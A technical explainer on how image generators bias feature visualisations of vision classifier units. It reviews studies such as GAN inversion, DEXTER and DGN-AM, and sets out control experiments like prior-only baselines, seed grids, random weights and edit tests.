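A generator's samples show what it can draw, but they don't show what it is unable to draw. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) looked for content missing from the images produced by GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms or churches.

They began by counting. A segmentation network labelled every pixel with one of 336 object classes, and the team compared the average area of each class in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. To sum up the differences in one number, they defined the Fréchet segmentation distance:

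FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

Here μ_g and μ_t are the mean pixel counts for each class in the generated and training images, Σ_g and Σ_t are the covariances of those counts, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. The distance is zero if the means and covariances match. The results for three bedroom GANs were:

| GAN | Distance | Some of the objects it draws too little |
|---|---|---|
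| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |

A Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars, fences, palm trees and signboards, and too much earth, river and rock. A generator with a low distance can still be unsuitable for some units. Even StyleGAN drew too few people, so it is a risky choice for a unit that may respond to people.

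The team then tried to reproduce individual photographs. Ideally, they would search for the code z whose image G(z) is closest to the photograph. This search gets stuck with a deep generator, so a poor match could be due to either the generator or the search. Bau and colleagues therefore split the generator into early layers g and later layers G_f, so that G(z) = G_f(g(z)), and searched for the activations r that g passes to G_f. G_f can draw every image that G can, so if G_f can't reproduce a photograph, G can't either.

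A separate network, trained to invert the generator, supplies the starting point. The search then adjusts r to bring the image closer to the photograph, while a penalty keeps r near values the early layers would produce. This method was more than 99% accurate on images the generator had made, so when it fails to reproduce a real photograph faithfully, the generator is the likely cause.

The generator drew plausible scenes without the missing objects, such as people and fences, rather than drawing those objects blurred or distorted. Sometimes it drew something else in their place. Given a dining table with a white tablecloth, the bedroom generator produced something like a bed with a white sheet. If a unit responds to laid tables, a search through this generator could therefore end at a convincing bed.

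The object counts describe images made from random codes, but activation maximisation can push the code towards images that the generator rarely draws. Inversion is therefore the more relevant test, although it can only prove that the generator can't draw something. G_f can draw more than G, so a faithful reconstruction by G_f doesn't show that G could have made the image.

An experimenter can adapt the test to a particular unit by taking photographs that activate it strongly, reconstructing them through the whole generator, and measuring the unit's activation again. If the activation falls sharply, either the generator can't draw something the unit responds to or the search failed to find the right code. Comparing the pictures by eye is not enough, because a reconstruction can look right and still lack that feature.

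A generator's realism is a poor guide to the range of images it can draw. Wang and Ponce describe FC6, the type of generator used in DGN-AM, as good at fitting arbitrary patterns but not particularly photorealistic. It may therefore be a better choice than a more realistic GAN for finding unexpected preferences.

Text-to-image models cover more subjects, but they also have gaps. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, all trained on the same huge collection of captioned web images. Each model generated images from the captions of 10,000 real images. The team then compared the real and generated images using a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, trained on the activations of DINOv2. DINOv2 is an earlier version of the network that Zhou and colleagues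 visualised.

All four models suppressed more features than they exaggerated. Suppressed features included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. Features that are rare in real images tended to have the largest errors, so an auditor looking for an unusual trigger would be relying on these models where they tend to be least accurate. The method can't detect gaps in anything that DINOv2 represents badly.

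Bohacek and colleagues scored each feature by how much a model suppressed or exaggerated it. The scores for the two versions of Stable Diffusion correlated at 0.82, but those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Repeating an analysis with a second generator is therefore a better check if the two are not closely related. Even then, the generators may share a fault, as all four models failed to draw plain white documents, and the team found no clear case of a feature that only one model exaggerated.

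### One generator for several networks

A generator trained on the same photographs as the network under study learns many of the same associations. A generator built from the network's own features also learns what that network distinguishes. Nguyen and colleagues tested how well such a generator works for other networks. They used the DGN-AM generator, which was trained on ImageNet to invert CaffeNet's fc6 layer, to visualise the output units of four other networks, and judged the images by eye.

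| Network under study | Training data | Architecture | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place classifier | 2.5 million photographs of 205 types of place | AlexNet, almost the same as CaffeNet | Good |
| Video-action classifier | 13,320 videos of 101 human actions | Heavily modified CaffeNet | Decent, but less sharp and clear |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 22 layers | Worse than CaffeNet's |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 50 layers | Worse than GoogLeNet's |

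The place classifier's results suggest that a change of training data does little harm if the architecture stays the same. GoogLeNet and ResNet learned from the same photographs as CaffeNet, so their poorer images must have another cause. Their features may differ from CaffeNet's, or the gradient may weaken on its way through so many layers. The video network differed from CaffeNet in both architecture and training data, so its results can't separate the two effects.

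Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, provide evidence from searches that use no gradient. They used the same generator with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes 20 images, measures the unit's activation for each, and uses the results to propose new codes. After 10,000 images, the synthetic image for CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit reached an activation of 72.4, while the highest activation from any of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs was 40.6.

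They repeated this for 100 units in each of four layers of CaffeNet, a place classifier and five much deeper networks. The synthetic images typically beat the best photograph in every layer except the early layers of two of the deeper networks. A version of the generator trained on photographs of places did about as well.

The CaffeNet generator can therefore draw images that strongly excite units in much deeper networks. This doesn't contradict the decline that Nguyen and colleagues saw, because they judged how recognisable the images were, not how strongly they excited the units. An image can strongly excite a unit and still be hard for people to interpret.

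A generator and a network trained on different data can still share some associations. One hidden unit in the place classifier responded to television screens in real photographs. DGN-AM's images for that unit also showed people on the screens, which the team took as more information about the unit. But the generator may have added the people, since screens in photographs often show them.

### Why a network's own generator biases comparisons

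When the network under study is CaffeNet, the DGN-AM code is a list of activations from its fc6 layer. If each generated image produced fc6 activations identical to its code, an output unit's activation would depend on the code only through the two layers above fc6. The search would then involve only those two layers, and the generator would turn the result into an image. In practice the activations match the code only approximately, but even that makes the search easier.

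The code also keeps everything in a photograph that CaffeNet's output units could use, since anything fc6 discards can't affect the layers above it. But ResNet may rely on a detail that CaffeNet discards. The generator then fills in that detail from what it learned in training, and the search can't adjust it separately.

The two-pixel example shows how this can distort a comparison. As before, the pixels have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that network A records only the first pixel, and that we train a generator to reconstruct images from A's record. With the lowest expected squared error, the generator draws

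G(z) = (z, 0.8z)

We can now use this generator, with the same penalty and weighting as before, for a unit in network A that responds to the first pixel and a unit in network B that responds only to the second. The image for A's unit is (2, 1.6), the same as with the earlier two-number generator. The image for B's unit is (1.6, 1.28), where the earlier generator gave (1.6, 2). The activation of B's unit drops from 2 to 1.28, and its image is A's image at 80% of the contrast. Someone comparing the two images would conclude that B has learned a weaker version of A's feature, although the two units respond to different pixels.

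Training a separate generator for each network takes a lot of computation, and differences between the images could then come from the generators. Nguyen and colleagues say that finding a prior that works equally well for different architectures is an open challenge. Until one exists, a fairer way to compare two networks is to train a generator from each and use both generators on both networks. A difference between the networks that appears with both generators is less likely to come from the advantage a network has with the generator trained from it.

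### Which changes come easily

A generator that can draw what a unit prefers may still make it hard to find, because its images change much faster along some latent directions than others. Suppose a unit responds equally to equal amounts of image change in an object's size and in the background shading, but moving the code a fixed distance changes the image 100 times as much along the size direction as along the shading direction. The gradient on the code is then 100 times larger for size, so a gradient step moves the code 100 times as far in that direction, and the same distance there also changes the image 100 times as much. After one step, the image has changed 10,000 times as much in size as in shading, so someone looking at the result would think that the unit ignores shading.

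Searching without gradients doesn't remove this bias. *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (2022) analyses 1,050 searches for AlexNet units with the FC6 generator. The algorithms tried new codes almost equally in all directions. But among the 800 directions that change the image most, the average distance the searches travelled along a direction had a correlation of 0.74 with the logarithm of its eigenvalue, which measures how fast the image changes along that direction. According to the paper, units can respond only to changes that appear in the image, so nothing guides the search along the weaker directions.

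An experimenter can measure this unevenness before choosing a generator. Wang and Ponce do so by computing the eigenvectors of JᵀJ and drawing the change that each one produces. Testing random directions would hide the unevenness, because each one mixes strong and weak directions and they all seem to change the image at a similar rate. The strong directions are much the same throughout a GAN's latent space, so measurements at a sample of codes describe the whole space well. In a test, 185 people noticed a change along the strongest directions 93.5% of the time but along the weakest only 48.5%, even though the steps along the weakest were five to ten times longer.

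The choice of latent space within one generator matters too. In a StyleGAN trained on faces, 12 of the 512 directions in the space of random inputs account for 99% of the total sensitivity, while in W, the space of style codes, it takes 124. A search in W can therefore produce more kinds of change. Another option is to take smaller steps along the most sensitive directions, which raised the activations that Wang and Ponce's gradient-free search reached with BigGAN.

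For a diffusion model, the Jacobian of the denoiser gives similar information. It describes how the denoised image changes when the noisy input x changes. With the best possible denoiser, it is

J(x) = I + σ²∇²log p_σ(x)

where I is the identity matrix, σ is the noise level and p_σ is the distribution of images with that much noise added. The denoiser preserves changes along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues and removes most of a change along those with small ones. For the two-pixel prior at σ = 1, it keeps 64% of a change that brightens both pixels equally, but only 17% of one that brightens one and darkens the other. In EnergyDPS, the unit's gradient passes back through this Jacobian. The method therefore weakens the signal from an edge detector much more than the signal from a unit that responds to overall brightness.

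*Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten and colleagues, 2026) uses these eigenvectors to study what diffusion models have learned about images. One test picture contained separate short lines, some of which lay along a hidden horizontal or vertical path. The leading eigenvectors joined them into continuous contours. In models trained on faces, the eigenvectors made coordinated changes, such as shifting both eyes together. When such a model is the generator, a unit that responds to a row of dashes might therefore appear to prefer an unbroken line, and a unit that responds to one eye might appear to need two.

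The eigenvectors apply only to one image at one noise level, and Yun and colleagues call this kind of analysis "local and anecdotal". An experimenter would have to repeat it for images close to those the search produces. The analysis is most useful for checking something specific, such as whether the denoiser allows a mower to change without the grass changing too.

### An illustration: a chest X-ray classifier

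Researchers use generators to explain chest X-ray classifiers, often by altering a patient's X-ray to show what affects the prediction. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, did this with an autoencoder and asked two radiologists to assess 240 predictions, half of them false positives. Compared with maps that highlight important pixels, the altered X-rays raised the radiologists' confidence in correct positive predictions by 0.15 on a five-point scale. Confidence in the false positives rose by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) instead adapts StylEx, which creates a latent space specific to one classifier, so the classifier has already influenced which changes are easy to make.

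In a hypothetical case, a classifier detects collapsed lungs. Many patients with a collapsed lung in its training set already had a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. An auditor wants to know whether the "collapsed lung" unit responds to the lung or to the drain. The auditor could use a generator trained on natural images, on chest X-rays from other hospitals, or on the classifier's own training set.

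Let two numbers stand for how strongly an image shows the collapse and the drain, and treat them like the two pixels. Suppose that their correlation is 0.8 in the training set and 0.2 at the other hospitals. The earlier formula, x = 2Σw, then gives the best image for each kind of unit:

| Generator's training images | Unit responds only to the collapse | Unit responds only to the drain |
|---|---|---|
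| Classifier's own training set | Collapse 2, drain 1.6 | Collapse 1.6, drain 2 |
| Other hospitals | Collapse 2, drain 0.4 | Collapse 0.4, drain 2 |
| Other hospitals, with no drains in the images | Collapse 2, drain 0 | Neither |

The generator trained on the classifier's own data hides the least, because its training images include the drains and anything else peculiar to that dataset, such as a metal marker that one hospital places in the corner of its X-rays. But it also adds the most, drawing a collapsed lung and a drain together whether the unit responds to the lung or the drain. The auditor can therefore hardly tell which of them the unit responds to.

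A generator trained on X-rays from other hospitals makes the difference clear, provided that some of those X-rays show drains. If none do, the image made for a classifier that relies entirely on drains shows no sign of a fault. The metal marker would also be missing from this generator's images if only the original hospital used it.

A generator trained on natural images probably can't draw a collapsed lung or a drain properly. It might draw a basket instead of ribs, or a cable instead of a drain. A cable would be a useful clue, because this generator's training wouldn't have linked cables with collapsed lungs, but the auditor could conclude almost nothing from the absence of one.

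For this audit, the generator trained on other hospitals' X-rays is the best starting point, once the auditor has checked that it can reconstruct X-rays with drains and that the classifier still responds to the reconstructions. The auditor can then use the generator trained on the classifier's own data to look for anything the first one couldn't draw. If a corner marker appears, the auditor should erase it from real X-rays and see whether the classifier's output changes before reporting a fault.

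## Testing whether a detail comes from the network or the generator

It helps to try the method first on a network whose preferences are already known, so there is a right answer to compare the images with. An experimenter can then check a detail in a generated image by changing the network, the generator or the random starting point and seeing whether the detail stays. If the detail is a suspicious marker in an X-ray, another check is to erase the marker from real X-rays.

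### Networks trained on altered photographs

DGN-AM's images mostly showed whole objects with natural colours and sharp textures. To find out whether these traits came from the network or the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 classes held ordinary ImageNet photographs and the other 1,000 held altered ones. Each network had its own alteration:

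- For the first network, the team cut each photograph into quarters and joined them in random order.
- For the second, they changed the order of the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green.
- For the third, they applied a Gaussian blur with a radius of 3.

They then visualised output units from both groups of classes without changing the generator, which had learned from ordinary photographs. Units for the ordinary classes often produced coherent, sharp objects in realistic colours. Units for the altered classes produced cut-up objects, pictures in the wrong colours, and objects with washed-out details.

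If the generator forced every image to be whole, sharp and naturally coloured, the two groups of units would have produced the same kind of picture. The experiment therefore supports Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the prior is not the only source of these traits. The experiment also had to produce pictures that look wrong in order to succeed, so a preference for attractive images can't explain the result. This partly answers a reviewer of their paper, who asked how more recognisable images could improve our understanding of a network when recognisability had no correlation with activation. Another reviewer asked how far the method just retrieves training images. It can't have retrieved the cut-up images, because the generator had never been trained on any.

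The experiment is less informative about ordinary networks. If the same objects appear in both groups of classes, only the blur distinguishes a blurred brambling from a sharp one, so training pushes one brambling unit to respond to blur and the other to sharpness. CaffeNet was never trained to distinguish whole objects from cut-up ones, so its units may depend much less on wholeness than the ordinary units in these three networks do.

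The experiment also doesn't rule out that the generator adds details in other cases. The alterations affect the whole picture and the unit's activation, so the search strongly favours images that reproduce them. But if a lawn mower unit ignores grass, removing the grass wouldn't raise its activation, so the search could leave it in.

A more controlled test would change only the backgrounds in the network's training images. One could cut mowers out of their photographs, paste them onto concrete, gravel and carpet, train a network on these images, and visualise its mower unit with the unchanged generator. If grass still appeared, the generator would almost certainly have added it. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a method that uses a generator.

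The team also judged the images by eye. They could have trained a separate classifier to tell cut-up photographs from whole ones and used it to score both sets of images.

The supplementary materials for the 2016 paper describe a related experiment on five classes whose generated images had not shown a typical view of the object: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. The team moved the training photos with typical, complete views in each class into a new class of their own. Such views were rare, so the team added altered copies (data augmentation) to bring each of the ten classes up to about 1,300 images. They then put the ten classes back into ImageNet and trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

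The units for the new classes produced a whole bus with wheels and windows, and a terrier and a tabby, both standing. The units for the remaining photographs produced partial or atypical views like the earlier ones. The generator can therefore draw a whole school bus, so an inability to do so doesn't explain the partial buses it drew for CaffeNet.

The team attributes the partial views to the very varied photographs those units had learned from. That is plausible, but this network also had to separate typical buses from all other buses, which trains the second bus unit to respond less to a whole bus. The typical-bus unit is unusual too. If the original class had about 1,300 photographs, only 26 of them (2%) showed a typical bus, so the unit learned from those and many altered copies. The team again judged the results by eye.

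### Hand-built units and planted faults

Xiao and Kreiman tested their gradient-free search on units they had built themselves. They took a channel from AlexNet's first layer and combined its responses at many positions, with positive weights in a central disc and negative weights in a ring around it. The search produced patterns that were confined to the correct area and grew or shrank with the disc. Another unit preferred a horizontal pattern in the centre and a vertical one around it, and the search recovered both.

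The right answer is much clearer here than for a trained unit. But anything drawn in the ring lowers the activation, so the search favoured images with an empty ring. A unit with a disc and no ring would be a harder test, because any pattern outside the disc would have to come from the generator or the starting point.

Planted faults can show whether people read the images correctly. Casper and colleagues recruited 100 people for each method they tested. Each person saw that method's images for all 12 planted faults and picked each fault's trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any method. No method worked for faults triggered by giving the whole picture a particular style, such as the texture of jellybeans.

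This is better than having the researchers judge their own images, because the participants did not know the answers and their results can be compared with chance. But it measures only whether people can recognise the trigger. If the generator put the fork on a plate of spaghetti, people would still choose "fork", and the method's score would not fall. Casper and colleagues also caution that networks tend to learn planted faults very strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find.

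Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59, and planted a gender bias in one of them. Both were trained on face photographs from the FairFaces collection. The unbiased classifier's training data had equal numbers of men and women in each age group. In the biased classifier's data, men were overrepresented in the younger group and women in the older one. For each age group, DEXTER generated 50 images that the classifier assigned to that group. A language model then captioned the images and wrote a report on possible biases.

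To check the reports, the team ran photographs from each classifier's training set through the same captioning and reporting steps. They then used a language model that turns texts into vectors to measure how similar the two reports were, with these results:

| Age group | Classifier trained with gender bias | Classifier trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 50–59 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

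We can't tell from these scores whether DEXTER distinguishes the biased classifier from the balanced one. The team compared each report with one based on the same classifier's training data, so a perfect method would score high in all four cases. An uninformative method might too, because the same language model wrote all the reports, to the same outline and about the same two age groups. The evaluation lacks scores for mismatched reports, such as DEXTER's report on the biased classifier compared with the report on the balanced photographs. If those were also about 0.9, the scores in the table would mean very little.

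The reports' conclusions are better evidence. Both reports on the biased classifier conclude that it may be biased, and both on the balanced classifier conclude that it is not. Guessing by coin toss would get all four right one time in 16.

However, the reports on the biased classifier also list biases that nobody planted. For the younger group, the report lists skin tone and idealised facial features before a "slight focus" on men. For the older group, it mentions the predominance of women but also lighter skin and youthful features, which are odd in pictures of people in their fifties. Stable Diffusion may draw such faces whatever the classifier prefers, or the classifier may have learned these biases. The experiment can't settle this, because the gender bias is the only one known to be in the classifier.

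People also rated how well each report identified the presence or absence of bias. The averages were 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5 for the biased classifier and 3.89 and 3.88 for the balanced one. But people knew from the questions whether the training data were biased. Having them guess from the report alone would have been a harder test.

A simpler check would be to compare the proportion of men in the 50 images with the proportion in images that Stable Diffusion generates from a plain description of the age group. If men were just as common in the second set, their prevalence in the 50 images would not be evidence of bias in the classifier.

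### What the generator draws without the network

A prior-only baseline is a set of images made by the same generator without any signal from the network under study. Carnemolla and colleagues provide one for DEXTER, although they present it as a comparison of prompts. They chose 30 ImageNet classes for which an earlier study had labelled the classifier's five most important features. In 15 classes, all five were "core", meaning they belong to the object. In the other 15, all five were "spurious", meaning they only tend to accompany it.

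For each class, Stable Diffusion drew 100 images from the class name alone, 100 from a description by ChatGPT and 100 from DEXTER's optimised prompt. The score is the number of images that the classifier assigned to the class. The table gives the average over 15 classes, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Prompt | Core-feature classes | Spurious-feature classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.40 (23.83) | 43.06 (38.86) |
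| ChatGPT's description | 78.53 (34.02) | 41.20 (40.78) |
| DEXTER's optimised prompt | 87.86 (15.14) | 63.00 (31.20) |
| Gain from optimisation over the class name | 1.46 | 19.94 |

For the core-feature classes, optimisation added almost nothing, often because the class name alone already scored 100, as it did for eight of the 15 classes, including lion, tiger and cello. A picture of a lion from DEXTER's prompt may therefore be what Stable Diffusion would have drawn anyway, so its details are weak evidence about the classifier.

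For the spurious-feature classes, optimisation raised the score by about 20 images in every 100. ChatGPT's descriptions did no better than the class name, so the gain doesn't come just from a longer prompt. But the scores vary widely between classes. If we treat the two sets of 15 scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. Comparing the prompts class by class would be more precise, because both were tried on the same classes.

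Scores are available for eight classes, because the team reran DEXTER's final prompts for them. For each class, three runs of 100 images gave nearly the same score (standard deviation at most 2.5), so chance in drawing the images explains little of the difference between classes. The prompt for "miniskirt" averaged about 97, while the class name alone had scored 19. The prompt for "volleyball" averaged 55, below the 66 for the class name. The classifier's influence is therefore clear for some classes and absent for others, which the overall average hides.

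Scores like these measure how much optimisation helps, but not which details it is responsible for. That requires counting how often a detail appears in images made with and without optimisation. For "dogsled", images made from the class name alone scored 98. If snow is about as common in those images as in DEXTER's, the snow in DEXTER's images is not evidence about the classifier.

A baseline is most sensitive when each optimised image is paired with one that started from the same point. Augustin and colleagues show such pairs in their work on classifiers that disagree. They first had Stable Diffusion generate an image from the prompt "a photograph of" and a class name. They then adjusted Stable Diffusion's inputs to raise the class's probability under a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes and lower it under a standard classifier. Both classifiers usually recognised the first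 image with high confidence. In the second, the object kept its shape but had smooth, almost cartoon-like surfaces, and the standard classifier's confidence fell to zero.

The two classifiers must have caused the change, because nothing else differed between the images. The cartoon style may still come partly from Stable Diffusion, which has learned from many cartoons and may tend to produce that style when the search removes texture.

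The baseline images for a mower unit have to show mowers. Random images from a generator trained on ImageNet will mostly show other things, so grass will be much rarer in them than in the optimised images, even if the generator adds grass to every mower it draws. An experimenter can prompt a text-to-image model for a mower, or generate many random images with an ordinary GAN and keep those that a separate classifier labels as mowers. This is harder with DGN-AM's generator because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, it has no natural way of sampling codes. One can encode photographs of mowers and have the generator redraw them, but then some of the grass will come from the photographs.

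If grass is equally common with and without the unit's signal, the images provide no evidence about whether the unit responds to grass. When the generator already puts grass in nearly every picture of a mower, even a unit that prefers grass can hardly increase how often grass appears.

Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether words from elsewhere in DEXTER could bias the result. The search normally starts with a random target word for each blank and replaces it as it finds better ones. For this test, they started with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final prompts scored 88.4 on core-feature classes and 65.3 on spurious-feature classes, slightly higher than the 87.6 and 63.0 they report with random starting words.

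The search can therefore recover from a bad start. But the usual start isn't much better, because it uses random words, which are also wrong. In an ordinary search for "grocery store", the successive target words included "coffin" and "factory". More importantly, both versions of the search use the same BERT and Stable Diffusion models, so any fault in either model affects both versions, and they can still score equally well.

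### Changing the unit, the generator or the weights

A pattern can also come from the random noise that a search starts with. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* tested steering strengths from 1 to 1,000, and a house-like structure appeared on channel 5 at a strength of 10. It was the only pattern at the lower strengths that seemed meaningful, but it also appeared for unrelated channels when the search used the same seed.

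Steering that weakly hardly changes the model's output, so the model would probably have generated much the same image from that noise without it. The researchers caught the mistake because they had used the same seeds for every channel. If they had used a new seed for each channel, the house would have appeared only once and seemed to be something that channel responds to.

Anyone can repeat this check by arranging the images in a grid, with one row per unit and one column per seed. A pattern that runs down a column comes from the seed, while one that runs along a single row and appears in no other depends on that unit. For raw channel 1214, the same study found butterfly shapes across seeds at one time-step, but only noise that changed with the seed at the other two.

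The grid does not identify details that the generator adds only to a particular kind of object. If the generator draws grass under every mower, grass will appear across the mower unit's row but not in the rows for teapots and violins, just as it would if the unit preferred grass.

A second generator can help with this problem if it has learned different associations. Most published comparisons don't examine individual details. Xiao and Kreiman tried generators trained to invert several layers of AlexNet, as well as a search directly over pixels, but compared them by the activation they reached. Two generators can reach the same activation even if only one of them adds grass to the image.

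Casper and colleagues found that how one uses a generator also affects the images. One of their methods searched for a change to the generator's internal activations, and another retrained the generator itself. The two methods gave visibly different images for the same planted faults, and people found some triggers more easily with one than with the other. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, although the margin was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues suggest that this is because each method favours different features, and they recommend using several methods.

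Pennisi and colleagues got flowers for "bee" with one generator and bees with another, but they had also changed the search method. A controlled comparison would keep the unit, the search method and the activation the same, and count how often a chosen detail appears in each generator's images. Researchers have used two generators to search for images that activate the same neurons in monkeys, but nobody seems to have published such a count for an artificial network.

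Randomising the weights of the network under study removes everything it has learned but keeps its architecture. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) used a generator to search for images that excite units in such a network. This is the closest published example of a check on the generator, although they designed the experiment to find out whether an untrained brain could already contain cells that respond to faces.

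Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and measured its units' responses to greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. A few hundred units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. The team visualised units in two ways. The first was Xiao and Kreiman's search, with a generator trained on ImageNet. The second, reverse correlation, uses no generator. It presents a unit with 2,500 images of bright and dark blobs, adds the images together with more weight on those that excite the unit more, and repeats the process starting from the result.

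Both methods gave face-like images for face-selective units. To measure the resemblance, the team averaged the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each image and 200 pictures of faces. With both methods, the average was higher for face-selective units than for units that preferred hands, horns, flowers or chairs.

The reverse-correlation images were made without a generator, so their face-like layout must come from the network, even though the network had random weights and had learned nothing. Such a network has not learned what skin or petals look like, so if realistic skin appears only in the images made with the generator, it probably comes from the generator. A random-weight run is therefore most useful alongside a method without a generator, as in this study.

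If a detail disappears when a trained network's weights are randomised, it depends on those weights in some way, but the generator may still have added it. The "lawn mower" output of an untrained network has nothing to do with mowers, so the search is unlikely to produce a mower for the generator to put grass under. The grass therefore disappears from the images whether or not the trained unit responds to it.

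Poorly trained networks help show how much of an image's quality comes from the generator. The supplementary materials from 2016 describe a network trained on only 10% of ImageNet. It classified all its training photographs correctly but only 20.2% of new ones, compared with 57.4% for a network trained on the full set. With the same generator, its images were worse but still recognisable, so a recognisable image alone is not enough to conclude that a network has learned the class well.

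### Edit tests

An edit test removes or changes one detail of an image and measures the unit again. If x is the image with the detail and x′ is the same image without it, the effect of the detail is

Δ = a(x) − a(x′)

Δ is zero for the irrelevant pixel in the two-pixel example. The other controls trace where a detail came from. An auditor usually wants to know whether the detail affects the unit's activation, and an edit test measures that directly.

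The main difficulty is changing only one thing. Painting the grass grey leaves an unnatural patch that may affect the unit, and a generator that replaces the grass with concrete may also change the mower's wheels. It is safer to try several fillings, and to make an edit of the same size somewhere that shouldn't matter. If replacing a patch of sky lowers the activation as much as replacing the grass does, the effect is not specific to grass.

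A small Δ can also be misleading if either of two details is enough to activate the unit. If a unit fires for either a mower's handle or its wheels, removing only one of them will hardly change its activation. The experimenter should therefore also add the detail to images that lack it. For the mower unit, this means testing four combinations: a mower on grass, a mower on concrete, grass alone and concrete alone.

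Augustin and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, changing a neuron's activation and watching sand appear or disappear around a fiddler crab. They did the same with a neuron linked to the class "prairie chicken", a kind of grouse. Raising its activation added dry grass and lowering it removed the grass, while the bird stayed almost the same.

As with the sand, the generator may change other things too. If dry grass tends to come with warm light, the picture may gain both even if the neuron responds to only one of them. In a direct edit test, the experimenter can replace the grass without altering the light.

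Adding a detail to pictures of something else gives stronger evidence. An earlier study had linked a direction in the classifier's last hidden layer to the class "great white shark". Augustin and colleagues started from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and raised the activation along that direction. The surface of the water changed, and the classifier labelled both pictures "great white shark", though the boat and the alligator were still visible and no shark was. This shows that a shark isn't necessary for the label. To confirm that the water's appearance is enough, one would paste real water of this kind into photographs of boats and check whether the label changes again.

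Carnemolla and colleagues edited the prompt instead of the picture, adding phrases from DEXTER's written reports to the class name. The average score over the 30 classes rose from 64.73 to 81.06, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 7 to 25 points. Scores rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100 for seven and fell for three. The largest fall was for "rifle", which lost 17 points after they added phrases such as "individuals in dark clothing".

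The team treat this as evidence that the reports describe what the classifier uses. That is reasonable on average, but a new phrase can change everything in a picture. The largest gain, 81 points, came from changing "a picture of a miniskirt" to "a picture of a miniskirt with women wearing miniskirts". The classifier may respond to women, or Stable Diffusion may simply draw a clearer miniskirt when someone is wearing it. Telling these apart would require editing the pictures themselves.

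### Grass under the lawn mower

Each control can detect some errors and miss others:

| Control | Error it can detect | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a known preference | The generator can't draw the known feature, or overrides it | Details that the generator adds for other units |
| Prior-only baseline | Crediting the unit with a detail that the generator draws just as often without it | Dismissing a detail that the unit does respond to, because the generator draws it anyway |
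| Same seeds with unrelated units | Mistaking a pattern from the starting noise for a preference | Details that the generator adds to one kind of object |
| Second generator | Trusting a detail that only one generator adds | Associations that both generators learned |
| Random weights | Crediting training with structure that appears without it | Details that the generator adds only once a trained unit leads it to an object |
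| Edit test | Treating a detail that has no effect on the unit as a preference | Effects that another detail can replace, or that come from a clumsy edit |

To see how they work together, suppose that 95 of 100 images from a text-to-image search for the lawn mower unit contain grass. The numbers in this example are invented.

The experimenter trains a network on images of mowers pasted onto concrete, gravel and carpet, then uses the generator to search for images that strongly activate the network's mower unit. Grass still appears in 80 out of 100 images, so this generator often adds grass that the unit hasn't learned to associate with mowers.

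In the prior-only baseline, the generator gets only the words "a lawn mower" and draws grass 93 times out of 100. The difference between 95 and 93 is smaller than its standard error, which is more than 3 points at this sample size. With the same seeds, the units for teapots and violins give no grass, so the grass doesn't come from the starting noise. It could still come from the mower unit or from the generator's tendency to put mowers on lawns. With random weights, the search finds neither mowers nor grass, which doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

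The second generator was trained mostly on catalogue pictures with white backgrounds. It draws grass in 10 of 100 pictures of mowers made without the unit's signal, and in 12 of 100 made with it. The signal makes little difference here either, although the number of pictures with grass could have risen much further.

For the edit test, the experimenter takes 50 real photographs of mowers on lawns, in which the unit's average activation is 20.0. Replacing the grass with concrete lowers the average to 19.7, as does replacing an equally large area of hedge or sky. Removing the mower and keeping the grass lowers it to 3. The unit responds no more to grass alone than to bare concrete. The experimenter can report that the unit responds to mowers and that grass makes no measurable difference.

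If the concrete had lowered the activation to 14 and the control edits had not, we should have concluded that the unit does respond to grass. The plain pictures of mowers would still have shown grass 93 times out of 100, so an experimenter who stopped at the prior-only baseline would have had no reason to suspect that the unit responds to it.

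## Generators in experiments on biological neurons

Neuroscientists studying what a neuron responds to have traditionally chosen the test images themselves. They can't try everything, because even a patch of 100 × 100 black or white pixels allows about 10³⁰¹⁰ images, and the best image may be one that nobody thought to show. Searching through a generator depends less on the experimenter's guesses, but it needs a substitute for backpropagation, because nobody can compute how a monkey's neuron would react to a slightly brighter pixel. The experimenter can only show an image and count the neuron's electrical pulses (spikes).

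### Evolving images from spike counts

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm, which treats the numbers in each code as genes. They used the DGN-AM generator without further training. An experiment ran as follows:

1. The program starts with 40 codes, whose images are blurred grey textures.
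2. The monkey keeps its eyes on a fixed point while each image appears for a tenth of a second.
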